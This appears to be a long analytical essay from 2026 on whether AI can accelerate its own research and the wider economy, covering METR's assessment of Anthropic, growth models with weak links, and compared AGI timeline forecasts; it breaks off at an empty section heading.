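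The closest experiment they describe is METR's July 2026 test of how much AI agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors' work cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement. The agents found improvements more cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. That spending covered both the agents' own computing and their experiments, so the test can't separate the two. Since experiments on such a small model are cheap, the agents probably ran out of good ideas before they ran out of compute. The agents' results come from a single run.

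How companies divide their compute provides some indirect evidence. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Chips running these models can't run experiments at the same time, so the company evidently thought the extra labor was worth some lost experiments. The share may have started close to zero, though, and the choice could make sense at today's scale even if experiments later became the main limit.

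A randomized trial on small models would need much less compute than one at the frontier, but its results might not apply to the largest training runs. Ho and Whitfill point out that testing a method at frontier scale takes enough compute for a frontier training run, which very few organizations have.

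## Whether AI can do the whole job of an AI researcher

Even a company with enough chips to test every promising idea would need AI that could do everything its researchers do to fully automate its research. Erdil doubts that such AI will arrive much before AI that can do remote jobs in general, because he considers AI research about as messy as other remote work. A researcher has to decide which problems are worth months of effort, notice when a surprising result is really a bug, and persuade colleagues to use scarce chips on an unproven idea.

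Chan and colleagues think companies may well automate AI research before most other work, because it is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. Automating it would also give a company a big advantage over its competitors. AI companies know this work better than any other, and have unmatched data on how their own staff do it.

Access to data may be the best of these reasons. In 2025, Erdil and his co-founders at Mechanize proposed training models on records of professionals at work. An AI company can collect such records from its own researchers, whereas a company that wanted to automate tax advice would probably have to buy them.

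The claim about clear measures of success is weaker. Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, gives a counterexample in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*. While developing the model Tülu 3, his team found that a small set of artificial examples of following instructions also improved the model's math and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find, which the team couldn't have reached by steadily improving one score. But such luck depends partly on how many experiments someone runs, and AI agents could run many if they had the chips.

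AI also seems to be getting better at research judgment. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

### When AI improves only part of the work

AI could speed up research a lot before it can do the whole job, but the speed-up might not last. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a system that has two necessary parts, whose computing costs add up:

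1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A is the efficiency of the whole system, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of its two parts. AI improves only the second part. The table shows what happens if each part initially requires 50 units.

| Improvement in the second part | Cost of the second part | Total cost | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 100 | None |
| 2 times | 25 | 75 | 1.33 times |
| 10 times | 5 | 55 | 1.82 times |
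| 100 times | 0.5 | 50.5 | 1.98 times |
| Unlimited | 0 | 50 | 2 times |

At the start, a 1% improvement in the second part makes the whole system about 0.5% more efficient. Once that part has improved tenfold, another 1% improvement adds only about 0.09%. A feedback loop that could sustain itself at first would therefore weaken and stall. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt.

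A spurt can also end when a component reaches its natural limit. If the low-level programs that run a model reach 50% of a chip's possible efficiency, research can at most double that figure. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making finished models run faster, and less with designing new kinds of models.

The same arithmetic applies to a researcher's week, in which the tasks that AI can't speed up limit the overall gain.

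But AI's role in research is still expanding. If AI couldn't speed up half of the original work at first, and that share halved every year, the maximum speedup would rise from twofold to fourfold after one year and eightfold after two. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could cause an intelligence explosion even if some tasks stayed hard to automate. They add that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow progress.

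### Narrow and broad abilities

An acceleration could also be limited to certain kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad abilities, which make it useful in the rest of the economy. The feedback loop requires only the narrow abilities, so AI could keep getting better at making AI training cheaper while improving slowly at running a hospital or settling a dispute between two departments.

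In their model, broad abilities accelerate only if better algorithms keep making AI more broadly useful. Suppose one doubling of algorithmic efficiency makes AI 10% more useful to a typical office, the next makes it 5% more useful, and the one after that 2%. Even if each doubling took half as long as the one before, usefulness would grow more slowly. This could happen if AI companies ran short of data on ordinary work. Algorithms could still keep improving, because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimization problems.

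This distinction matters for Erdil's forecasts because a narrow acceleration could meet his test for a software-only singularity, which is about the speed of algorithmic progress, and hardly change the date when AI can do all remote work. But the narrow loop might also lead to a discovery with broad effects. Cunningham and colleagues mention algorithms that let a model learn from very few examples while it is in use. Such algorithms would remove the obstacle that Dwarkesh Patel considered most important for office work.

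### Lossy self-improvement

Lambert expects AI to help improve AI without setting off runaway progress. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that a runaway requires models to keep improving themselves, with each generation bringing bigger gains than the last and no growing friction. He thinks friction will undermine these conditions, and that progress will look closer to linear than exponential in retrospect.

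Agents can already run experiments that lower a model's error on a single test. Part of the friction is that a leading model has to be good at many things at once. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in getting the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at something else. He also says that software for automatically finding better model designs, which excited many people during his PhD from 2017 to 2022, never changed his job.

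Lambert also expects each additional agent to contribute less. A researcher gains a lot from directing three or four agents, but few people can get more out of 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. He expects AIs that manage other agents to run into the same problem before long, because similar models tend to come up with similar ideas. METR's NanoGPT test, in which agents soon ran out of improvements, gives this view some support.

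Lambert's last source of friction is company politics. People decide which projects get chips, and he doubts they will hand over billions of dollars' worth of computing to AI systems doing research. I find this less convincing, because if AI-run experiments produced better models, a company that refused to pay for them would fall behind competitors that paid for them.

Lambert argues mainly against a fast takeoff, and his argument is compatible with short timelines. He thinks AI could soon meet the popular definition of AGI, a drop-in replacement for most remote workers, though he expects its uneven abilities to make the comparison with human workers awkward.

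### What AI companies measure

Anthropic estimates the share of its research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude completes the work with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and those models may miss the same aspects of good research that Claude misses.

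Even if the 26% is accurate, it doesn't measure how much faster research is going. If that work now took no time and the other 74% took as long as before, research would be only 35% faster. For research to go twice as fast, AI would also have to help people do the remaining work about 1.5 times as fast.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor. That is about 25 hours, roughly what one agent would log running around the clock. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the figure measures how much work people hand to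 agents and can't show how many researchers the agents could replace.

OpenAI's other results suggest that people still do the parts of the job Erdil expects to last. In the six months before the announcement, people had to intervene at least once in over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. High-level planning accounted for very little of what the agents wrote. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but OpenAI notes that it also had much more computing power.

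OpenAI sorted the agents' work using a list of research tasks from Epoch AI, which warns that such a list isn't enough to monitor or forecast automation. OpenAI's success rates are also limited because another AI agent assessed whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Those tasks may be the ones that need the most judgment.

At least one AI system has carried out a research project from start to finish. The system, cited by Chan and colleagues, came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper good enough to pass peer review at a workshop of a top conference, where standards can be lower than for the main program.

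OpenAI reports that agents' success rates on its researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July, at several levels of difficulty. In September, Ramez Naam argued that AI's performance on OpenAI's real research tasks had been flat, which looks too pessimistic, at least for everyday research work. But GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced people can solve in hours or days, according to Chan and colleagues.

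Surveys of staff are even harder to interpret. METR (2026) asked technical workers how much AI increased the value of their work. They estimated that AI multiplied it by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, and METR suspects that they had in mind past findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated research, it concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small. It also criticized Anthropic for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

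*When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, concludes that existing evidence isn't good enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. Nearly all of that evidence comes from what companies choose to publish.

### A threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless try to calculate whether the feedback loop is already strong enough to keep speeding up without more staff or chips. In their model, this happens if the product of three quantities is above 1:

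- the returns to research effort (r)
- how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms become more efficient

They set the returns to 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year. They estimate the third quantity at 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. An estimate of 6.5 means that a 1% improvement in efficiency raises a model's score by about 0.065 points.

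If returns are 1, the loop sustains itself only if that 1% improvement increases research effort by at least 1%. One percent for every 0.065 points is about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

The real increase seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, while 15% per point would have required more than a ninefold gain.

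The weakest input is the estimate of how much research effort rises with AI's abilities. Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence for it, and they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. That figure also describes people's own productivity, but research depends on chips as well. If labor accounted for half of research effort, a fourfold gain in labor would only double the total, a gain of about 4% per point.

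METR researcher Thomas Kwa tried another way to estimate the gain, using the amount of code that Anthropic's staff merged per day. That amount was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming that each line of code was worth as much as before, Kwa (2026) concludes that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total output. Some of his colleagues disagree.

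Averaging over 16 points creates an error in the other direction. Suppose the first 12 points raised productivity only 1.5-fold and the last four brought the total increase to fourfold. The gain would then have been 3% per point at first but 28% per point recently, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the gain per point is probably rising.

The returns to research are also uncertain. The next table shows how the threshold changes with other estimates of how fast algorithms improve, assuming research effort still triples each year.

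| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% |

Anson Ho estimates tenfold growth, counting more than the first stage of training. At that rate, the 9% would already be above the threshold. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold because companies run so many coding agents. Faster growth in effort would lower the returns and raise the threshold.

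The estimate of 6.5 comes from data on computing power. Applying it to algorithms assumes that doubling efficiency has the same effect as doubling training compute. If many improvements help only in larger training runs, the true figure is lower when compute stays fixed, and the threshold is higher.

These errors are large enough to put the result on either side of the threshold. Cunningham and Whitfill call the calculation "very loose" in their METR research note and describe it as a first draft.

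### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic said it had not seen a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace would require AI to raise productivity by about ten times as much as it had observed. That would be about 40-fold if the observed gain was fourfold. The essay guesses that making researchers' work about five times as fast would be enough.

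On November 5, 2026, the nonprofit METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its researchers had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data, including test results for unreleased models, and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers a speedup of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times plausible.

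METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

The doubling is therefore evidence that AI can considerably speed up its own development before it can do a researcher's whole job. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists people and makes few fully autonomous contributions, although there were signs that this would soon change. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

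The result also makes Anthropic's 40-fold requirement look much too high. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees thought the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. By Cunningham and colleagues' reasoning, such a doubling would pass the 15% threshold if the newer model scored less than about five points higher than Mythos 5. But the employees' estimates came from informal Slack polls, which METR considers very weak evidence.

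The exact size of the acceleration is doubtful for several reasons. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. The benchmarks mostly cover tasks that are easy to check, so the acceleration could be mostly limited to such tasks. Infobae adds that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look faster. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusions.

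Still, the finding surprised some people. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt had expected progress to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026. Lambert had predicted no obvious acceleration in his reply to *AI 2027*. He was right that people would remain central to the work, but a doubling is hard to reconcile with linear progress unless it turns out to be temporary.

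METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

Anthropic's software progress is still well short of the tenfold speed-up that Erdil's test requires. If half of earlier progress came from software, as Davidson and Houlden assume, a 1.9-fold overall acceleration means that software is improving about 2.8 times as fast as before. If progress depended only on researchers' time, AI would have removed about 64% of the time each advance takes, and a tenfold speed-up would require it to remove 90%. Much of the further saving would have to come from AI taking over planning, judging results and rescuing stuck agents, which people at these companies still do.

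## Automation across the whole economy as the slower route

Erdil expects AI progress to speed up enormously only after AI is doing most of the work in the economy, when the extra output can fund the chips and data that AI research would otherwise lack.

### Reinvesting what AI produces

Suppose AI takes over much of the work in offices, warehouses and factories. Companies produce more with the same staff, and some of the extra output goes into chips, data centers, power plants and robots. Wider use of AI also generates more training data. The new chips run more AI workers, better models take over more tasks, and output rises again.

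Ordinary investment runs into diminishing returns because companies can build machines but not people. A second laptop for every employee adds less than the first. But investment can also produce AI workers, so the more jobs AI can do, the less a shortage of people holds back growth.

A simple growth model shows how much work AI would have to automate to speed up growth substantially. Suppose 60% of output goes to wages, the number of workers stays constant, better methods raise productivity by 1% a year, and companies can substitute fairly easily between tasks. If AI can do a share *a* of the work people do now, long-run growth is 1% / (0.6 × (1 − *a*)).

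| Share of human work AI can do | Long-run growth per year |
|---|---|
| None | 1.7% |
| 10% | 1.9% |
| 20% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 3.3% |
| 80% | 8.3% |
| 95% | 33% |
| All | Keeps rising |

Growth stays under 4% even when AI does half the work, and most of the acceleration comes when people have little left to do. That is why Erdil's loop gives no early boost. The table leaves out the one-time gain from each task AI takes over and assumes AI doesn't speed up research. Still, the last row is consistent with a review by the economists Trammell and Korinek, who find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even without automated research. They think automating research alone might not do so.

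AI revenue currently funds very little of AI's expansion. The combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic is about 0.1% of world output, and less than a fifth of what the four largest technology companies plan to invest in 2026. Most of the money for new chips therefore comes from older businesses and investors.

The economic feedback loop is also slow. Ord argues in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that how long each round of a feedback loop takes is pivotal but neglected. If each round doubles output and takes five years, about as long as building an advanced chip factory, output grows by an average of 15% a year, whereas with six-month rounds it quadruples every year.

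### Weak links

The growth model above probably overstates how easily plentiful kinds of work can replace scarce ones. Charles Jones, whose 1995 research equation underlies models of the software loop, thinks some tasks are "weak links" that hold back everything else. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer now gives us 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but we aren't 100 million times more productive. Someone still has to decide which calculations are worth doing, even though computers can do them almost instantly.

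Spending on computers fits this explanation. In a chart from Jones, information technology's share of the US economy stays between roughly 3% and 4.5% from 1985 to 2025. Businesses used vastly more computing, but its price fell so fast that spending on it hardly changed as a share of output.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate how much output would rise if machines could do some tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost:

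new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of total costs that those tasks account for today, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Suppose half of an economy's costs go to tasks that AI then makes free. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and output rises by a factor of 1 / (1 − 0.5), or 2. It then stops growing, because people can do only a limited amount of the other half. The table applies the formula to other cases.

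| Tasks that become free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of costs | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Cognitive work, a third of costs | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Half of all costs | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 95% of all costs | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3 in their main calculations. If remote-capable jobs account for about 28% of US output, as Erdil estimates, this value implies that free and unlimited remote work would raise US output by only about 15%, which seems very little for such a large change.

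The calculation assumes that the people AI replaces don't move to other work. If they took up the remaining tasks and were as productive as the people already doing them, the exponent would rise to 1 / (1 − σ). Output in the worked example would then quadruple instead of doubling, and automating cognitive work at a σ of 0.3 would raise output by 78% instead of 19%. An accountant would need time to become an electrician, so the gain would probably start near the lower figure and rise as people retrained.

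Weak links can also protect jobs. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, but Jones notes that there are now more radiologists and they earn more. Radiologists do more than read scans, and reading scans faster can make the rest of their work more valuable.

### How slowly growth would speed up

Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which AI automates research as well as production. New ideas make machines better at more tasks, which leads to more ideas. Growth speeds up in both versions of their simulation, but surprisingly slowly.

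In one scenario, machines improve relative to people at the average pace of American business since 1950, about 3.6% a year. Growth reaches only 2.5% in 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be if growth never sped up. In another scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, about 9.5% a year. Growth approaches 10% in 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people.

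The faster simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the historical US rate, so its dates are too early to treat as forecasts. The more useful result is that an explosion takes about 40 years even under very favorable assumptions.

The slower simulation is close to the threshold for an explosion. When the human share of tasks shrinks toward zero but never reaches it, Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of all the feedback together as roughly:

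(0.5% + 1.43 × x) / 3%

Here x is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Growth eventually explodes if the result is above 1. The slower simulation's x of 1.7% gives a result just below 1, and the faster one's 4% gives about 2. A small increase in the pace of automation could therefore be enough to make growth eventually explode. But the difference would not be noticeable for a long time. In the slower simulation, growth looks the same for 75 years whether AI eventually automates every task or people always have to do 3% of them.

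The historical estimates behind these simulations are weaker than the mathematics. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over and when, an exercise they call a "heroic measurement". If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, machines may have improved only 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people, rather than 3.6.

Economists and AI researchers read this work very differently. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) considers Jones's case for modest growth strong. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to happen earlier than Jones does, and so predicts growth of at least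 30% by 2040.

Bayesian Investor also objects that the model has a fixed set of tasks, so businesses can't get around a bottleneck by inventing different work. Jones and Tonetti allow new ways of doing old tasks, such as replacing an ox and plow with a tractor. They also tried adding new products that require new tasks, and say many of their predictions stayed the same.

### Combining the loops

An economic feedback loop can contribute to an explosion even if it is too weak to cause one by itself. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strengths of separate feedback loops add up, and that progress accelerates if the total is above 1. For example, a software research loop with a strength of 0.8 would fade on its own. If extra output also paid for enough chips and data to add 0.3, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate.

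Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives about a 50% chance that better software alone could keep AI progress accelerating, 65% for better chip technology alone and 80% for producing more chips alone. This partly supports Erdil, because the feedback loop most likely to work is the one that involves building more physical things. But that loop is also the slowest, and it requires machines that can do factory and construction work.

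*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines such loops in one economic model. If AI automated the same share of tasks in every sector, including research, growth would become explosive once that share reached 13%. Automating 8% would double the long-run growth rate. The simple growth model earlier in this section shows almost no acceleration at 13%, because it leaves out AI's improvements to technology.

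Research on computer hardware is the most important area to automate. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, estimates that automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in ordinary production. Hardware research has historically had much weaker diminishing returns than research in other sectors, and better chips help every sector that uses AI.

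In the most striking simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years. Erdil would doubt that AI could do all software research while automating so little other work.

The 13% threshold and the six-year simulation are also calculated without weak links. Both use an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, so plentiful AI work can always make up for scarce human work. Davidson and colleagues believe bottlenecks are important in practice, and warn that just above the threshold, growth could take many decades to explode. They also show that automating new tasks fast enough can overcome the bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti would agree, since growth also explodes in their simulations once machines can do every task. The two groups disagree mainly about how quickly AI will take over the remaining tasks.

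### Three years or several decades

In 2023, Tom Davidson estimated a median of 2.9 years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, with an 80% interval of 0.8 to 12.5 years. In his model, partly capable AI helps improve software and chips, which provides more effective compute for training the next systems.

Several of the model's simplifications make this estimate too fast. The model assumes that people immediately move to other useful work when AI takes over their tasks, and it leaves out shortages of training data and decisions by companies or governments to slow down. Still, even the top of the 80% interval is much shorter than the transitions that Jones and Tonetti simulate.

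The estimate covers what AI could readily do and leaves out how soon businesses would use it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect most of the delay to come from adoption, which they think will take decades. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of new AI methods, the development of applications, and adoption by people and organizations.

Researchers can build a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, from patient records in a laboratory. But a company then has to turn the model into a product that works with a hospital's software, and the hospital has to test the product, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Prospect reports that Narayanan and Kapoor found that attempts to use AI in this way often failed in real hospitals. Self-driving cars had similar delays because unusual situations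 on the road kept causing problems.

Older technologies also took a long time to spread. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners rearranged the buildings and the work to suit the motors. Jones says electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy, and US income per person kept growing at about 2% a year throughout. He suggests such inventions may have kept growth from slowing, in which case AI might do the same without raising it.

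Erdil, Jones, and Narayanan and Kapoor all expect a slow start but disagree about what follows. Erdil expects explosive growth once AI has automated most work. Jones thinks growth could explode, but only after machines have taken over nearly all the weak links. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread like electricity or the internet, without causing explosive growth. Erdil's economic forecast would be wrong if AI could do every remote job in 2045, as he expects, but the economy were still growing at 3% in 2060.

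### How they answer their critics

The word "normal" has caused some confusion. As O'Reilly notes, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will transform society but don't think it is unprecedented. They later published a guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, to clear up common misunderstandings and compare their view with *AI 2027*.

Their critics argue that AI could break the historical pattern because, unlike electricity, it can help improve itself. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, published a reply to the essay. A reader's comment on the project's site compares the essay's view of self-improvement to athletics, where runners keep getting faster but by smaller and smaller margins. The reader thinks AI might well escape these diminishing returns. Narayanan's answer, in O'Reilly's account, is that adoption lags behind ability and that this would also be true of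 self-improving AI.

This is a good answer for hospitals, courts and power companies, where a better model doesn't remove the need for testing or legal responsibility. It is much weaker for AI companies, which can use a new model internally before anyone else has it. Capable AI could also shorten some delays by connecting old software systems, writing training materials or running tests. And an AI worker that could learn a job the way a new employee does might require less reorganization than electric motors did.

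### What firms report

Business use of AI has so far risen steadily but not explosively. When the Census Bureau asked US firms the same question eight months apart, the share using AI rose from 18% to 22% (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026, *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*; Alex Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). If the odds that a firm uses AI keep growing at that pace, half of firms will use it after about three and a half more years and 90% after about nine.

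These dates are for any use of AI, and a firm can say it uses AI long before it lets AI run a department. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the deeper changes will take longer. But the survey could miss employees who use AI without telling their managers, and counting firms gives a small shop the same weight as a company with 100,000 employees.

Large companies are moving faster. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. In the executive survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, an even smaller share of firms had seen an effect on productivity.

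Flat profit figures don't prove that AI is having little effect. A count of companies reporting gains doesn't rise when one company's gain grows from small to large. Competition can also force companies to pass the benefits to customers through lower prices, so profits hardly change even when workers produce more.

AI companies' revenue has grown far faster than the number of firms using AI, so existing customers must be spending much more. Counting adopters therefore understates how quickly AI is spreading through the economy. New companies could speed this up by organizing themselves around AI from the start and taking business from older competitors. But most firms haven't yet reported the broad gains in output that Erdil's loop would require.

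## What surveys and past forecasts show

Median dates for advanced AI range from 2027 to 2116, though few of them are for the same milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the views of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records. The Metaculus figures below combine forecasts from the website's users and come from its July 2026 list of AGI questions. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) cites a 2023 AI Impacts survey of AI researchers. The newest dates come from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which came out five days after METR's report on Anthropic.

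| Forecaster | Milestone | Median date | Condition | Made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that makes human AI researchers obsolete | 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 | None | July 2026 |
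| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 | None | July 2026 |
| Ord | AI able to take over the world, and doubling the pace of science | 2038 | None | 2026 |
| Erdil | Full automation of remote work | 2045 | None | April 2025 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI, by a demanding definition | 2047 | Arrival before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 | Arrival before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
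| AI Impacts, AI researchers | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | No major disruption to science | 2023 |
| AI Impacts, AI researchers | Machines can fully take over every occupation | 2116 | No major disruption to science | 2023 |

Only the first two rows reflect METR's report. Lifland's median date for an AI that makes human researchers obsolete moved from about 2030 to 2027 in less than three months. In August, even the most aggressive version of his group's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be making progress 1.7 times as fast by November, which is what they think METR's findings imply. They then extrapolated from the new data in several ways and got dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. These methods mostly rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

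Other forecasters have also changed their estimates. Zvi puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who proposed the four-year test for a slow takeoff, as seeing a "reasonable chance" of a mass-casualty disaster or the overthrow of the government within six months. It adds that most people in AI safety still expect such extreme risks to be a few years away. The community is small, and many of its members reacted to the same report, so their forecasts can easily share the same mistake.

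### How much of the spread comes from definitions

The Forecasting Research Institute counts a system as AGI only if it can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. One occupation that is hard to automate could delay AGI under this definition for years. The forecasts are also for when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which could take longer than building it.

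The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which they gave an 80% chance. On the same assumption, their 25% and 75% dates are 2039 and 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so without the assumption the median would be later, in the late 2050s.

The researchers' two dates, 2047 and 2116, differ mostly because of wording. One question was about tasks and the other about occupations, but an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation. The gap of nearly 70 years suggests that many respondents hadn't thought carefully about either question. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* notes that answers also changed a lot depending on whether respondents had to give a probability for a set year or a year for a set probability.

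How much time a forecaster expects between the automation of coding and the automation of all remote work depends on how fast they expect takeoff to be. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would follow an Automated Coder within three years, so the choice of milestone changes his forecast by only a few years. Erdil expects AI to write most code long before it can do every engineer's job, so the choice could change his forecast by much more.

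Definitions can't explain the largest gap in the table, however. The AI Futures forecasters' white-collar milestone requires AI to be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, a standard of ability at least as demanding as the Institute's. Yet they give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, more than two decades before the experts' median. Part of the gap comes from their condition, since a pause or new regulation would delay these dates, but even without that the two groups disagree a great deal about the technology. According to the AI Futures Project, some of its forecasters only adopted the condition in August 2026, which makes their older dates harder to compare with their newer ones.

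### Early dates that failed

In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1988 Hans Moravec compared computers with the brain and predicted that AGI would arrive in 2010. In 1999 he changed the date to 2040, which increased the expected wait from 22 years to 41.

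Proponents of long timelines can argue from this history that experts mistake progress on the problems they work on for progress on the whole task. Simon had seen computers solve problems that seemed to require intelligence, but he didn't foresee Moravec's paradox. Today's forecasters may be making the same mistake with coding.

But a list of failed predictions leaves out those that could still come true. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used a method similar to Moravec's to predict AGI in the late 2020s, which no longer looks absurd. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* therefore says the method has a surprisingly good record, although that judgment assumes AGI will arrive fairly soon.

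Forecasts also depend heavily on the forecasters' models. During 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its dates for full coding automation three to five years later, more because it had improved its model than because of new evidence. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

### Late dates that moved closer

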